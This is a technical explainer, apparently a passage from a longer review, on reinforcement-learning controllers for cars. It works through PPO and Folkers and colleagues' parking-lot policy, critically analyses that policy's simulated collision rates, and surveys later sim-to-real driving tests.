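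In their experiments, values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. The best results for balancing a pole on a cart had γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot, the best λ was between 0.96 and 0.99. The parking-lot settings fall within the ranges for the cart task, and their λ is just below the range for the robot. At 0.1 seconds per step, an error 1.1 seconds after a command has half the weight of an immediate one. The policy therefore has to learn about the consequences that appear several seconds after a bad steering command mostly through the value network.

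The value network trains on the same data. A standard method adds each estimated advantage to the value the network predicted when the car was in that state, then trains the network to match the sum. The parking-lot paper prints the network's cost function as −Â², but the minus sign must be an error, since minimising −Â² would make the predictions worse.

### Proximal policy optimization

The advantages are estimated from driving recorded under the policy before the update, so they describe that policy. After several updates on the same data, the new policy may visit different states and choose different commands, so the data no longer describes its driving. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated updates without any restraint often ruin a policy by changing it too much.

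An older algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), imposes an explicit limit on the average difference between the old and the new policy. This requires a fairly complicated optimisation at each update. PPO gets a similar effect from a change to the objective, so ordinary gradient methods can handle it. It compares the two policies by the ratio

ξ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability density of the recorded command a in state s. The ratio is 1 before the first update. The objective, averaged over the recorded steps, is

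L = average of min( ξÂ, clip(ξ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ).

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Training maximises L. The parking-lot paper minimises −L, which is equivalent. Its controller used ε = 0.1, so the clipping range is 0.9 to 1.1.

This is a small change, as the steering example shows. The old policy had a mean of 0.60 rad/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 rad/s, and the recorded steering command was 0.75 rad/s. If the mean rises to 0.628 rad/s and nothing else changes, that command becomes 1.1 times as likely as before. If the mean rises to 0.71 rad/s, it becomes about 1.3 times as likely.

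The table applies the objective to a ratio of 1.3, and to the opposite case of 0.7, for advantages of +2 and −2.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | none |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −2.6 | makes the command less likely |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | makes the command more likely |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.8 | none |

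In the first row, the command was good and the new policy is already more likely to output it. The minimum is the clipped value of 2.2, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so this step no longer pushes the policy to make the command more likely. In the second row, the command was bad but has become more likely, perhaps because an update based on other steps changed the same weights. The minimum is the unclipped value, so the objective still pushes the ratio back down.

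If PPO used the clipped term alone, the second row would have no effect and the mistake would remain. Taking the minimum removes the incentive for further change only where the change has already gone far enough in the direction that seems to help. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this asymmetry is why the objective gives a cautious estimate of the improvement.

Lee (2026) stresses in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that clipping limits the incentive to change the policy, but the ratio can still leave the range. Even a hard limit on the update would not keep the car from hitting something, because it would control only how quickly the policy changes during training.

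Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three training runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, worse than random. With clipping, it was 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. The parking-lot controller used a somewhat more cautious setting than the best one in these tests, although none of the tasks involved driving.

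In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO in total reward comes from details that appear only in PPO's code or that papers mention as minor additions. Clipping may therefore not be the main reason PPO works well, and a parking-lot controller rebuilt with every formula and setting in the controller's original paper could still perform differently from the original.

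### Simulated experience and training time

At the start of each training episode, the simulator gives the car a random speed and steering angle and randomly chooses a target and a closed boundary around the drivable area. In the full version, it also adds other vehicles as obstacles. The bicycle model moves the car in steps of 0.1 seconds. The episode ends when the car reaches the target, hits an obstacle or the boundary, exceeds 3.3 m/s or has driven for 250 steps (25 seconds).

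Training repeats one cycle. The current policy drives until it has recorded 16,384 steps, which takes at least 65 episodes. The algorithm estimates the advantage for each step and then makes 16 updates to both networks, each on a random batch of 1,024 steps. The main settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |
| Advantage parameter λ | 0.95 |
| Clip parameter ε | 0.1 |
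| Steps recorded per cycle | 16,384 |
| Updates per cycle | 16 |
| Steps per update | 1,024 |
| Weight of the value network's cost | 0.1 |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.00005 |

Sixteen batches of 1,024 make 16,384, so each recorded step contributes to one update on average. Folkers and colleagues use "epoch" and K differently from the original PPO paper. They call a whole cycle of driving and updating an epoch, and K = 16 is their number of updates. In the original PPO paper, an epoch is one pass through the recorded data, and K is the number of passes. Setting K to 16 in standard PPO software would therefore reuse every step 16 times.

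The policies needed at most 350 training cycles of 16,384 steps each, for a total of 5,734,400 steps, or about 159 hours of simulated driving. Wayve's car learned to follow a lane in at most 37 minutes of training, but on a single road. The parking-lot policy practised on at least 22,000 randomly generated tasks in simulation, which required no safety driver.

The paper gives training times of 5, 9 and 15 hours. They refer to different versions of the training:

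| Training | Cycles | Time per cycle | Total time | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With other vehicles | up to 350 | 150 s | 14.6 h | 159 h |
| Without other vehicles | up to 350 | 90 s | 8.75 h | 159 h |
| DRIVER without other vehicles | under 200 | 90 s | under 5 h | under 91 h |

The abstract's five to nine hours therefore apply only to training without other vehicles, which is faster because the simulator can skip the detailed calculation of what the car perceives. Policies trained this way still handled obstacles about as well overall, presumably because they had already learned from the boundary of the drivable area to avoid blocked cells in the grid. The times are also for a single policy, and the car needs both DRIVER and STOPPER. Training them one after the other takes up to about 14 hours without other vehicles, or 29 with them.

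The networks ran on one GTX 1080 graphics card and the simulator on one core of an Intel Xeon processor. Even the slower version simulated 27 minutes of driving every 150 seconds, including the time for updates, or about 11 times faster than real time.

### Running the controller on the car

For the real car, Folkers and colleagues combined one DRIVER and one STOPPER into a single controller. An obvious rule for switching is to use STOPPER when the target speed is zero. In training, the target stays in place and the episode ends when the car reaches it. On the real car, the software keeps updating the target as the car moves, so the car keeps driving until the software gives it a place to stop.

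Every 20 milliseconds, the network receives a state estimate from an extended Kalman filter. A Kalman filter predicts the new state from the old one, then corrects the prediction with the latest measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose it predicts that the car has travelled 10.00 m with a standard error of 0.1 m, and a sensor measures 10.30 m with a standard error of 0.2 m. The sensor's variance is four times as large, so its measurement gets a fifth of the weight and the new estimate is 10.06 m. The extended version handles curved motion by approximating it as linear around the current estimate.

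The network's 1.2 milliseconds per command, on an ordinary desktop processor (an Intel Core i7-4790), take up only 6% of the 20-millisecond cycle.

The car receives a command every 20 milliseconds, five times as often as in training, where each step lasted 100 milliseconds. This difference matters less because the network outputs acceleration and steering rate, which are defined per second rather than per step. Steering at 0.6 rad/s turns the wheels by 0.06 rad in 100 milliseconds, whether that is one step in training or five on the car. If the network had output a change in angle per step, the real car would have steered five times too fast. Shorter steps also let the controller correct errors sooner. At top speed, the car travels 33 cm between commands in the simulator but less than 7 cm on the road.

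Even with a shorter time step, the simulator would differ from the real car because, in the published equations of motion, the simulated car accelerates and turns its wheels exactly as commanded, without delay. A real motor and steering system take time to respond, so a policy trained this way may issue further corrections before the first has taken effect. The recorded drives were still smooth, at speeds low enough that the car travels only a few centimetres during a short delay.

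*The OPA3L System and Testconcept for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Folkers, Wellhausen and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's next system, which included these delays in its vehicle model but used model predictive control instead of a learned controller. It steers a Passat of the same type and supplies commands 50 times a second, as often as the learned controller did. The group wanted one method for every manoeuvre, and the optimiser can treat a safe distance from parked and moving obstacles as a constraint. The car drove 1.6 km through a suburb of Bremen at up to 30 km/h, on narrow roads shared with pedestrians and cyclists.

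## How safely the parking-lot controller drove

Folkers and colleagues tested their policies on 10,000 randomly generated tasks in the simulator they had used for training. All the test tasks included other vehicles as obstacles, although two of the four policies were trained without them. The tasks ended under the same rules as the training episodes. For every policy, 0.0% of the tasks ended because the car exceeded 3.3 m/s.

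| Policy | Obstacle vehicles in training | Success | Collision | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVER | yes | 90.7% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| DRIVER | no | 87.5% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| STOPPER | yes | 80.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| STOPPER | no | 82.9% | 14.5% | 2.6% |

Even the best policy crashed in about one task in 16. Since no task lasts longer than 25 seconds, the policy crashed on average at least once per seven minutes of simulated driving. The tasks are harder than an ordinary drive around a parking lot because each one starts the car at a random speed and steering angle among randomly placed obstacles.

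### How precise the collision rate is

A different set of 10,000 random tasks would have produced a slightly different collision rate. If every task has the same probability p of ending in a collision, independently of the others, the number of collisions in n tasks follows a binomial distribution, and the measured rate typically differs from p by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate is called a 95% confidence interval, because intervals calculated this way contain p in about 95% of repeated experiments.

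The standard error of DRIVER's 6.1% is √(0.061 × 0.939 / 10,000) = 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points, so the interval runs from 5.6% to 6.6%.

This estimate is precise, but only for one trained network in one simulator. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that training DRIVER again from different random weights would produce a policy with a different collision rate, or for the different mix of situations in a real parking lot.

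### Training without obstacle vehicles

In Folkers and colleagues' results table, DRIVER succeeded less often, earned slightly less reward and had 72% more collisions when trained without obstacle vehicles. Its only improvement was fewer time-outs. The collision rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 5.2, so the choice of test tasks can't explain the increase. Folkers and colleagues nonetheless conclude that policies trained without obstacle vehicles are about as good as the others, and that DRIVER's is even better. The table contradicts their claim about DRIVER.

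STOPPER's success rate did improve, from 80.8% to 82.9%, so the two names may have been swapped in the text. But STOPPER also crashed in more tasks, 14.5% compared with 11.5% before. Its success rate rose only because time-outs fell by 5.2 points, more than the 3-point rise in collisions. Perhaps it had learned to drive less hesitantly near obstacles.

The average reward does not reflect this trade-off. STOPPER scored 1.0 when trained without obstacle vehicles and 0.967 when trained with them, scaled so that the better version gets 1. A developer who chose by reward would have picked the version that crashed more. This can happen because the reward contains no penalty for a collision.

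As further evidence that a policy can handle obstacles it never trained on, Folkers and colleagues present a task in which STOPPER drives around a vehicle in its lane, along with an attention map. They made the map by squaring the outputs of the network's first convolution and summing its 30 feature maps at each position. The totals were high around the car, at the corner where it had to turn, near the target and at the obstacle. However, the map shows only where the first layer responds strongly, and later layers could discard that response. A more direct test is to change the grid and see whether the command changes. Folkers does this in his thesis by disturbing the grid with single points and lines.

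### Starts that no controller could have saved

Folkers and colleagues also argue that many of the collisions were not the policy's fault, because the car's initial heading, speed and steering angle "very often" made it infeasible to avoid the obstacles. In reality, they add, such a situation would trigger an emergency brake, a separate safety system that can override the controller.

*Inevitable collision states* formally defines such a start as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the vehicle does. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle 2 metres from a wall at 100 km/h. A car in a dead-end alley is not in such a state if it can still stop, even if it can never get out.

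Folkers and colleagues don't report how many of DRIVER's roughly 610 collisions began in such a state, which they would need to do to support their argument. Researchers have since made similar counts for recorded drives. In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) used an optimiser to search for an evasive path at each moment of a drive, given the paths the other vehicles actually took. If no such path exists, the collision has become unavoidable. Their equations assume small changes of heading, which suits a highway but not a sharp turn in a parking lot.

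LaValle writes that there is generally no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is doomed. This is much easier in the parking-lot simulator because the obstacles stand still. If any path avoids a collision, the car can follow the same path while braking as hard as the simulator allows. It then moves more slowly at every point, so it never has to turn the wheels faster than before. A start is therefore doomed exactly when the car hits something on every such braking path. Braking takes at most 2.75 seconds, or 28 steps, and only the steering can vary, so a program could try thousands of steering sequences for each failed start.

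Even without this count, the published results limit how many of STOPPER's collisions doomed starts can explain. Whether a start is doomed doesn't depend on the policy. The better DRIVER avoided a collision in 93.9% of its tasks, so no more than about 6.1% of the starts can have been doomed. If STOPPER faced the same mix of starts, at least 5.4 percentage points of its 11.5% collision rate came from starts that a better controller could have survived. For the STOPPER trained without obstacle vehicles, it is at least 8.4 points of 14.5%. This reasoning fails if a doomed DRIVER reaches its target, and so ends the episode successfully, just before it would have crashed, which is possible only if the target is less than 4.5 metres away.

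DRIVER collided in 6.1% of tasks, and most of those collisions could still have been unavoidable from the starting position. But even if nine in ten were, it would have crashed in about one in 155 of the remaining tasks.

From some starts, a collision may also be unavoidable only because the controller can't brake harder than 1.2 m/s². Yan and colleagues assume the cars in their simulation can brake at up to 8 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 3.3 m/s stops in 0.7 metres instead of 4.5. An emergency brake could therefore prevent many of these collisions, but the policy was tested without one.

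*ParkingWorld* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer parking policy in a simulator where no starting position makes a collision unavoidable. Every test starts in a collision-free position, and the policy commands speed instead of acceleration, so the simulated car can stop at once. The policy is therefore responsible for all of the collisions, which occurred in 4% of 200 simulated trials.

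### Evidence from the real car

The published results from the Volkswagen Passat consist of one longer drive and three short scenarios. On the longer drive, the car circled the parking lot five times. It kept to the middle of the lane, straightened up immediately after each turn and followed nearly the same path on every lap, except at the start and where another vehicle affected its commands. In the three short scenarios, it made a sharp turn, drove around an obstacle before stopping, and stopped in front of a blocked lane.

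These drives show that a policy trained entirely in simulation could control a full-size car around real obstacles. They don't provide a failure rate, because Folkers and colleagues don't report how many drives they made, how far the car travelled or how often a person had to take over. A year earlier, Kendall and colleagues had reported the number of interventions for each of their policies. Folkers and colleagues describe the five laps as an example but don't explain how they chose them. The plotted path comes from the car's own position estimates, so it wouldn't reveal an error in those estimates. The paper gives no measurements of how close the car came to any obstacle.

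The University of Bremen's *important steps towards automated driving*, a press release about the same project, reports that the car avoided obstacles and made emergency stops in demonstrations on the university parking lot. It contains no counts either, and doesn't identify which controller drove the car. The project also had a controller based on model predictive control, so these demonstrations may not have used the neural network.

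More recent projects have published outcome counts for real cars. Yu and colleagues made 20 attempts with their policy on a Changan CS55. The car parked successfully in 16, ran out of time in three and nearly collided in one, as judged by the driver from the distance to obstacles. In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of this approach 20 times in each of five scenarios. Across the 100 attempts, the car parked successfully in 71, collided in 17, ran out of time in eight and left the permitted area in four.

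Counts this small leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simple formula, runs from 0.9% to 24% for the one near-collision in 20 attempts and from 58% to 92% for the 16 successes. The closest competing method in the same test parked successfully 13 times, so the two could easily be equally good. Still, a reader can calculate how uncertain these results are, which is impossible for the Passat.

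### Limits built into the design

Several of the controller's limits follow from its design, so more training would not remove them. The most important is its top speed of 3.3 m/s. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 1.2 m/s², a car travelling at 3.3 m/s stops in 3.3² / 2.4 = 4.5 metres. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), about four times that speed, it needs 13.9² / 2.4, or about 80 metres, which is almost 18 times the distance.

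The front wheels also take 0.92 seconds to turn from one steering limit to the other, a change of 1.1 rad at 1.2 rad/s.

| | At 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) | At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop at 1.2 m/s² | 2.75 s | 11.6 s |
| Distance to stop at 1.2 m/s² | 4.5 m | 80 m |
| Distance to stop at 8 m/s² | 0.7 m | 12 m |
| Distance travelled during a full steering swing | 3.0 m | 12.7 m |

For the first half of the steering swing, the car keeps turning the wrong way. At 3.3 m/s with a 2.8 m wheelbase, its heading changes by another 9 degrees before the wheels are straight. The policy has to start an S-shaped manoeuvre around an obstacle early enough to allow for this.

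The low speed also keeps the bicycle model valid. With the wheels fully turned at 3.3 m/s, the sideways acceleration is about 2.4 m/s², around half the limit that Polack and colleagues suggest for a road with a friction coefficient of 1. On packed snow, with a coefficient of perhaps 0.3, the limit would be only 1.5 m/s², so the model could fail even at this speed. At 50 km/h with the wheels fully turned, the model would predict 42 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can produce. A faster version of the controller would therefore need a different simulator.

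The assumption that other vehicles stand still matters even at parking-lot speeds. During the 2.75 seconds the car needs to stop, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 4 metres, so someone well to the side of the car's path when it starts braking could be in front of it before it stops. An oncoming car at 3.3 m/s would cover 9 metres in the same time. If the policy starts braking 4.5 metres away, which could be enough for a parked car, it would brake too late for an oncoming one.

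The policy can't learn to anticipate such movements because it has no memory of earlier grids. The controller receives a new grid every 20 milliseconds, so it can react to a vehicle's movement only after it has moved. If an obstacle disappears from the grid because something blocks the laser scanners' view, the network has no record that it was there.

The grid's resolution limits how narrow a gap the car can use. With half-metre cells, for example, an obstacle 10 cm from the car's path and one 40 cm away could fall in the same cell and be indistinguishable. Li and colleagues used 5 cm cells and had their car park in a slot 2.1 metres wide, which left about 10 cm on each side. However, covering a large area takes many more cells when they are this small. A grid that extends 80 metres ahead would need 160 half-metre cells in that direction, or 1,600 cells of 5 cm.

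To handle moving traffic in their 2022 urban system, Folkers and colleagues in the Bremen group tracked each detected road user with a separate Kalman filter. The motion planner checked possible paths against the predicted positions of moving objects.

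## From simulation to real vehicles, 2019 to 2026

Folkers and colleagues' policy drove a real car without any training on one, but at no more than 12 km/h. A car whose brakes respond 0.2 seconds late travels an extra 67 cm at that speed and an extra 6 metres at 108 km/h, so simulator errors that hardly matter in a parking lot can be serious on a motorway. Researchers use the term sim-to-real gap for the differences between simulator and vehicle that make a policy drive worse on the road.

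Simulation differs from real driving partly in sensing. A simulator can give the policy the exact position of every object, while a camera misses whatever is hidden or far away. The vehicle's motion also differs. The same steering angle produces a wider curve on a longer vehicle, and Steinecker and colleagues point out that the sideways forces on a tyre change with its temperature, pressure and load. Real actuators respond late and gradually, which the bicycle model ignores. These errors compound in a closed loop, because a late response takes the car to positions that were rare in training.

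### Car following with a late response

Delay is the easiest part of the gap to study on its own. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Longitudinal Dynamic versus Kinematic Models for Car-Following Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to keep a fixed distance behind a car that drives at a constant 30 m/s. The follower starts at 27.5 m/s with a gap 2.5 metres too long. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy receives the gap error e and its rate of change ė, and outputs an acceleration u of at most 2.6 m/s² in either direction. The reward is

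r = −α|e| / 10 − β|u| / 2.6,

where the weights α and β add up to 1. Lin and colleagues concede that classical control would suit such an easy task better. They chose it because dynamic programming, which searches a grid of all permitted states, can compute the best possible driving for comparison.

They trained the policy with DDPG in a simulator that carries out every command at once, and it came close to the optimum. They then tested it on simulated cars whose actual acceleration a follows the command according to

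ȧ(t) = (u(t − φ) − a(t)) / τ,

with a delay φ of 0.2 seconds and a time constant τ of 0.5 seconds, a value suited to a petrol car. After a new command, nothing changes for 0.2 seconds. The acceleration then closes 63% of the remaining difference every half second.

| Car in the test | Result with the same policy |
|---|---|
| Responds at once | close to the optimum |
| 0.2 s delay | slightly worse, but the gap error returns to almost zero |
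| Gradual response, τ = 0.5 s | takes longer to settle |
| Both | never settles: the gap swings between 0.73 m too long and 0.22 m too short |

To see why, suppose the follower is accelerating at 1 m/s² to catch up, and the policy commands zero acceleration at the right moment. In the training simulator, the speed stops rising. With the delay and the gradual response, the car gains another 1 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.7 m/s. It gets too close, so the policy commands braking. The braking also lasts too long, the car falls back, and the policy accelerates again.

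Whether the swings die out depends on how strongly the policy reacts. If the simple rule u = 4e + 4ė replaces the network and the car responds at once, the rule removes a small gap error without overshooting. A standard stability calculation shows that the car still settles with either the delay or the gradual response alone. With both, each swing is larger than the last until the acceleration limit stops the growth. The gentler rule u = e + 2ė settles even with both, but it corrects errors more slowly. In a simulator without delay, only the penalty on large commands favors the gentler rule during training.

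To compensate for the delay, Lin and colleagues included it in training and expanded the policy's state from two numbers to five by adding the car's actual acceleration and the two pending commands. The policy needed this information because the same gap and speed can lead to different outcomes, depending on which commands the car has yet to carry out. The new policy required a larger network and 1.5 million training steps instead of 1 million, but it came close to the optimum for the delayed car. The parking-lot network receives neither its previous commands nor the car's acceleration, so it couldn't have learned this kind of correction.

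This was all in simulation, where the lead vehicle drove at constant speed and the delay was fixed and known. With a real car, engineers first have to find out how it responds.

### A model of one real car in Parma

Maramotti, Capasso and colleagues (2022) did this with a second neural network in *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy drove a car through a neighbourhood of Parma, Italy, with speed limits between 4 and 8.3 m/s (14 to 30 km/h). Every 100 milliseconds, the policy output an acceleration and a steering angle.

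The network's main input was a top-down view of 50 by 50 metres, with separate layers for obstacles, drivable space, the path to follow and stop lines. It received the last four images of each layer, along with the car's speed, the speed limit, the ratio of the two, and its own last steering and acceleration commands. The car could build the same view from its perception software and a detailed map, so this input differed little between simulation and the road.

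Acceleration and steering had separate rewards. A car just below the speed limit received a reward of about 0.009 per step, while one just above it received almost nothing. The reward also penalised abrupt changes. If consecutive accelerations differed by 1 m/s², the penalty was 0.05, more than five times the maximum speed reward for that step. The network was first trained to imitate simple rule-based drivers, because imitation had matched their performance at a point when reinforcement learning from random weights had not yet produced an acceptable policy.

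Maramotti and colleagues knew that the real car would respond late, so they first smoothed the simulated car's response with a low-pass filter. The filtered response still differed clearly from the real car's steering. They then recorded a human driver's pedal and steering inputs along with the car's response, and trained a three-layer network, deep_response, to reproduce that response. They added the network to the simulator and trained a second policy.

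Both policies reached their goal every time in simulation, but they performed differently on the road. The policy trained with the filter steered erratically, and a person sometimes had to keep the car from leaving the road. The policy trained with deep_response never needed such help. Both policies had received their own last commands and several past images, so this information was not enough without a simulator that responded like the car.

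The training scenarios contained no other vehicles, and people had to take over to avoid other road users. Maramotti and colleagues did not count these interventions as failures. They also note that they could not test whether deep_response would suit a different car. If it doesn't, each new car model would need its own recordings and a newly trained policy.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

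The largest road test involving such policies avoided the problem by giving the network much less to control. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities and carmakers put 100 cars into the morning rush hour near Nashville, Tennessee. The cars were meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form in dense traffic when drivers brake and accelerate more than necessary. Vanderbilt University's *World's largest open-track traffic experiment being conducted in Nashville Nov. 14–18* (2022) announced five days of driving on a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24.

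In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe the learned controllers, which they trained with PPO. The deployed version chose the speed and gap settings of the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which a driver would normally choose with buttons. The cruise control uses a forward-facing radar to hold the set speed or, behind a slower car, the set gap. The network did not steer, and it acted on the engine and brakes only through this complete commercial controller and the car's own safety functions.

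*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a central server above the network that combined reports from the test cars with commercial traffic data about three minutes old and sent each car a target speed. The Toyotas accepted acceleration requests, while the Nissans and Cadillacs accepted only cruise-control settings. The team ruled out commanding torque directly because it would have required changes that were harder to undo, and most of the cars had to go back to their manufacturers.

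Jang and colleagues had also trained a policy that commands acceleration directly, which they did not use in the test. Such a policy needs considerable protection. In the simulator, a failsafe brakes at 3 m/s² if the time to a collision falls below 6 seconds, calculated as if the car were driving faster than it is. For example, if the car and the one ahead are both travelling at 30 m/s, the calculation uses 35 m/s for the car behind, so the failsafe brakes when the gap is below 30 metres. Another rule makes the car accelerate if it falls too far behind, because without some limit on the gap, the policy could save the most fuel by stopping on the motorway.

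To avoid modelling the whole motorway, the team replayed recorded drives on Interstate 24 as the leading car and simulated an automated car and human drivers behind it. With automated cars making up 4% of traffic, the deployed controller reduced fuel use per mile by 3% in a simulated bottleneck and by 17% to 23% in a stop-and-go wave. It saved no fuel in free-flowing traffic. The component for slow traffic would have saved 25% there, but only by cutting the average speed by more than a quarter, so the team designed the controller to switch to another component at high speeds. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar savings of over 15% for related policies on recordings with many waves.

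The effects on the road are hard to attribute to learning. According to the survey *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the team tested controllers based on mathematical models that week as well as learned ones. Learning was evidently not necessary to dampen a wave. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues used the motorway's cameras to show that a single car with one of the model-based controllers, a hand-designed feedback rule, reduced the speed oscillations around it.

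### A virtual car for the real one to follow

In 2025, Steinecker and colleagues found a way for a learned policy to set both speed and path while conventional software controls the actuators. The policy drives a virtual car that obeys the bicycle model exactly, and a conventional controller makes the real car follow it.

The original policy outputs an acceleration and a steering rate. Steinecker and colleagues recorded a million samples of its driving in simulation, with noise added to the commands, and trained a second network to predict the next 40 pairs of commands. At 0.1 seconds per step, these describe a path for the next four seconds. The virtual car carries out only the first pair before the network predicts a new sequence.

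A Stanley controller, a classical method that corrects both the car's heading and its distance from the path, steers the real car along the virtual one's path. The acceleration comes from the alignment law

a_real = a_virtual + 1.5 (s_ref − s_real) + 1.0 (v_ref − v_real),

where s is the distance along the path and v the speed. The reference is the virtual car's state one step earlier, so the real car stays about 0.1 seconds behind. Suppose the virtual car accelerates at 0.5 m/s², and the real one is 10 cm behind the reference and 0.2 m/s too slow. The command is then 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85 m/s².

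If the real car falls more than two steps behind, the virtual car waits for a step. If the real car gets ahead, the virtual one advances two steps at once. The virtual car can't drive on without the real car, which carries the sensors that detect the road.

They tested this on a 1.9 km route around a closed, paved area, at speeds of up to 11 m/s (40 km/h).

| Difference between real and virtual car | Mean | Maximum |
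|---|---|---|
| Along the path | 6.8 cm | 50 cm |
| Across the path | 2.9 cm | 18.5 cm |
| Speed | 0.11 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

The largest errors all occurred as the car set off, and the sideways error then stayed below 10 cm. These figures measure how well the real car copied the virtual one, not how well either followed the road, because Steinecker and colleagues deliberately did not evaluate the policy's performance. They expect the method to cope with changes in tyres, friction and weather, but the results come from one route on one surface. They acknowledge that it may fail when a car drifts, because the virtual car can't slide and the real one then can't copy it.

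### From a simulated town to a Ford van

The virtual car addresses only the vehicle's response. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) also tried to close the gap between simulated and real sensing. They started with policies trained in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator that gave the policies a perfect 14-layer top-down map. A real van has no such map, so they built one from a single front camera. One network labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. A geometric projection that assumes flat ground then transfers the labels to a 20-by-20-metre map.

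In the second bridge, the policy outputs a desired curvature κ and a desired speed instead of steering and throttle commands. Software on the vehicle computes the steering angle as arctan(Lκ), where L is the wheelbase. For a curve with a 10-metre radius, the simulated car with its 2.875 m wheelbase needs a steering angle of 16 degrees, and the van with its 3.67 m wheelbase needs 20. If the policy had commanded 16 degrees directly, the van would have driven a curve with a radius of almost 13 metres. A PID controller operates the throttle and brakes based on the current speed error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Adapting this system to the van took about 30 minutes and required no driving data for training.

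The policy first learned the new commands over a million steps with the perfect map, then trained for another 500,000 steps with maps built from simulated camera images. An earlier attempt to change the commands and the maps at the same time had made training unstable. The second phase was necessary because the camera map is poor. It labels 51% of the area as road, compared with 31% in the perfect map, and its vehicles and pedestrians hardly overlap with the true ones. But the camera map is steady from one image to the next, so the policy can adapt to its errors.

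On 23 December 2025, the team tested two policies, VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL, on a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. Both were trained with rewards computed partly by a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text. VLM-RL's reward compares each scene with fixed descriptions of a clear road and a collision. DriveVLM-RL's reward also assesses specific hazards, such as a pedestrian about to cross. The vision-language model runs only during training. The policy on the van is a small network that takes 2 milliseconds to compute each command.

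| Scenario | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Driving around a static obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Responding to a stop sign, with pedestrians in some trials | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The remaining trials failed because the safety driver intervened or the van did not finish in time. At the stop sign, the driver intervened 4 times with DriveVLM-RL and 16 times with VLM-RL. Even the better policy, with 15 successes in 20 trials, has a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 89% for its success rate. A separate safety layer also limited the van to 15 km/h and could trigger emergency braking, so the results reflect both the policy and this layer.

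Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the policies to their rewards, since both used the same bridges. The difference is too large to be chance in the second and third scenarios. However, they tested only one trained network per reward, and repeated training with the same reward can produce policies that drive very differently, as the early results in TORCS showed. A few more training runs for each reward would show whether the rewards caused the difference.

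The results in simulation were worse. On test routes in dense traffic, DriveVLM-RL's success rate was 57% with the perfect map and direct commands. It fell to 37% with the new commands, and to 27% when the camera map was used as well. Of the 30 episodes in that last setup, 9 ended in collisions and 13 ended because the car ran a red light. Feeding the camera map to the original policy without any adaptation gave 20%, so both bridges and the extra training together added two successes in 30 episodes. In towns absent from training, success fell to between 0% and 10%, with or without the bridges. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the van did better because its tasks were short, slow and isolated.

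### The assumptions behind a transfer guarantee

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the expected return on the road:

J_real ≥ J_sim − L_r L_π ε_seg / (1 − γ) − L_r v² T² ε_pid / (2(1 − γ)) − 2R_max d / (1 − γ)².

The first deduction is for errors in the map, the second for errors in following the commanded curve, and the last for remaining differences between the simulated and real camera maps. The proof makes these assumptions:

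- A small change in the map changes the policy's output by at most L_π times as much.
- A small change in the vehicle's state changes the reward by at most L_r times as much, and no reward exceeds R_max in size.
- The average difference between the simulated and real maps is at most ε_seg.
- The curvature the vehicle drives differs from the commanded curvature by at most ε_pid at every step.

The quantity d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

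The second deduction shows why speed matters so much. At speed v, a constant curvature error of ε_pid moves the car sideways by up to v²T²ε_pid / 2 in time T. With an error of 0.01 per metre, the car can move 9 cm sideways in one second at 15 km/h, but almost a metre at 50 km/h. Actuator delay affects the bound only through the curvature error.

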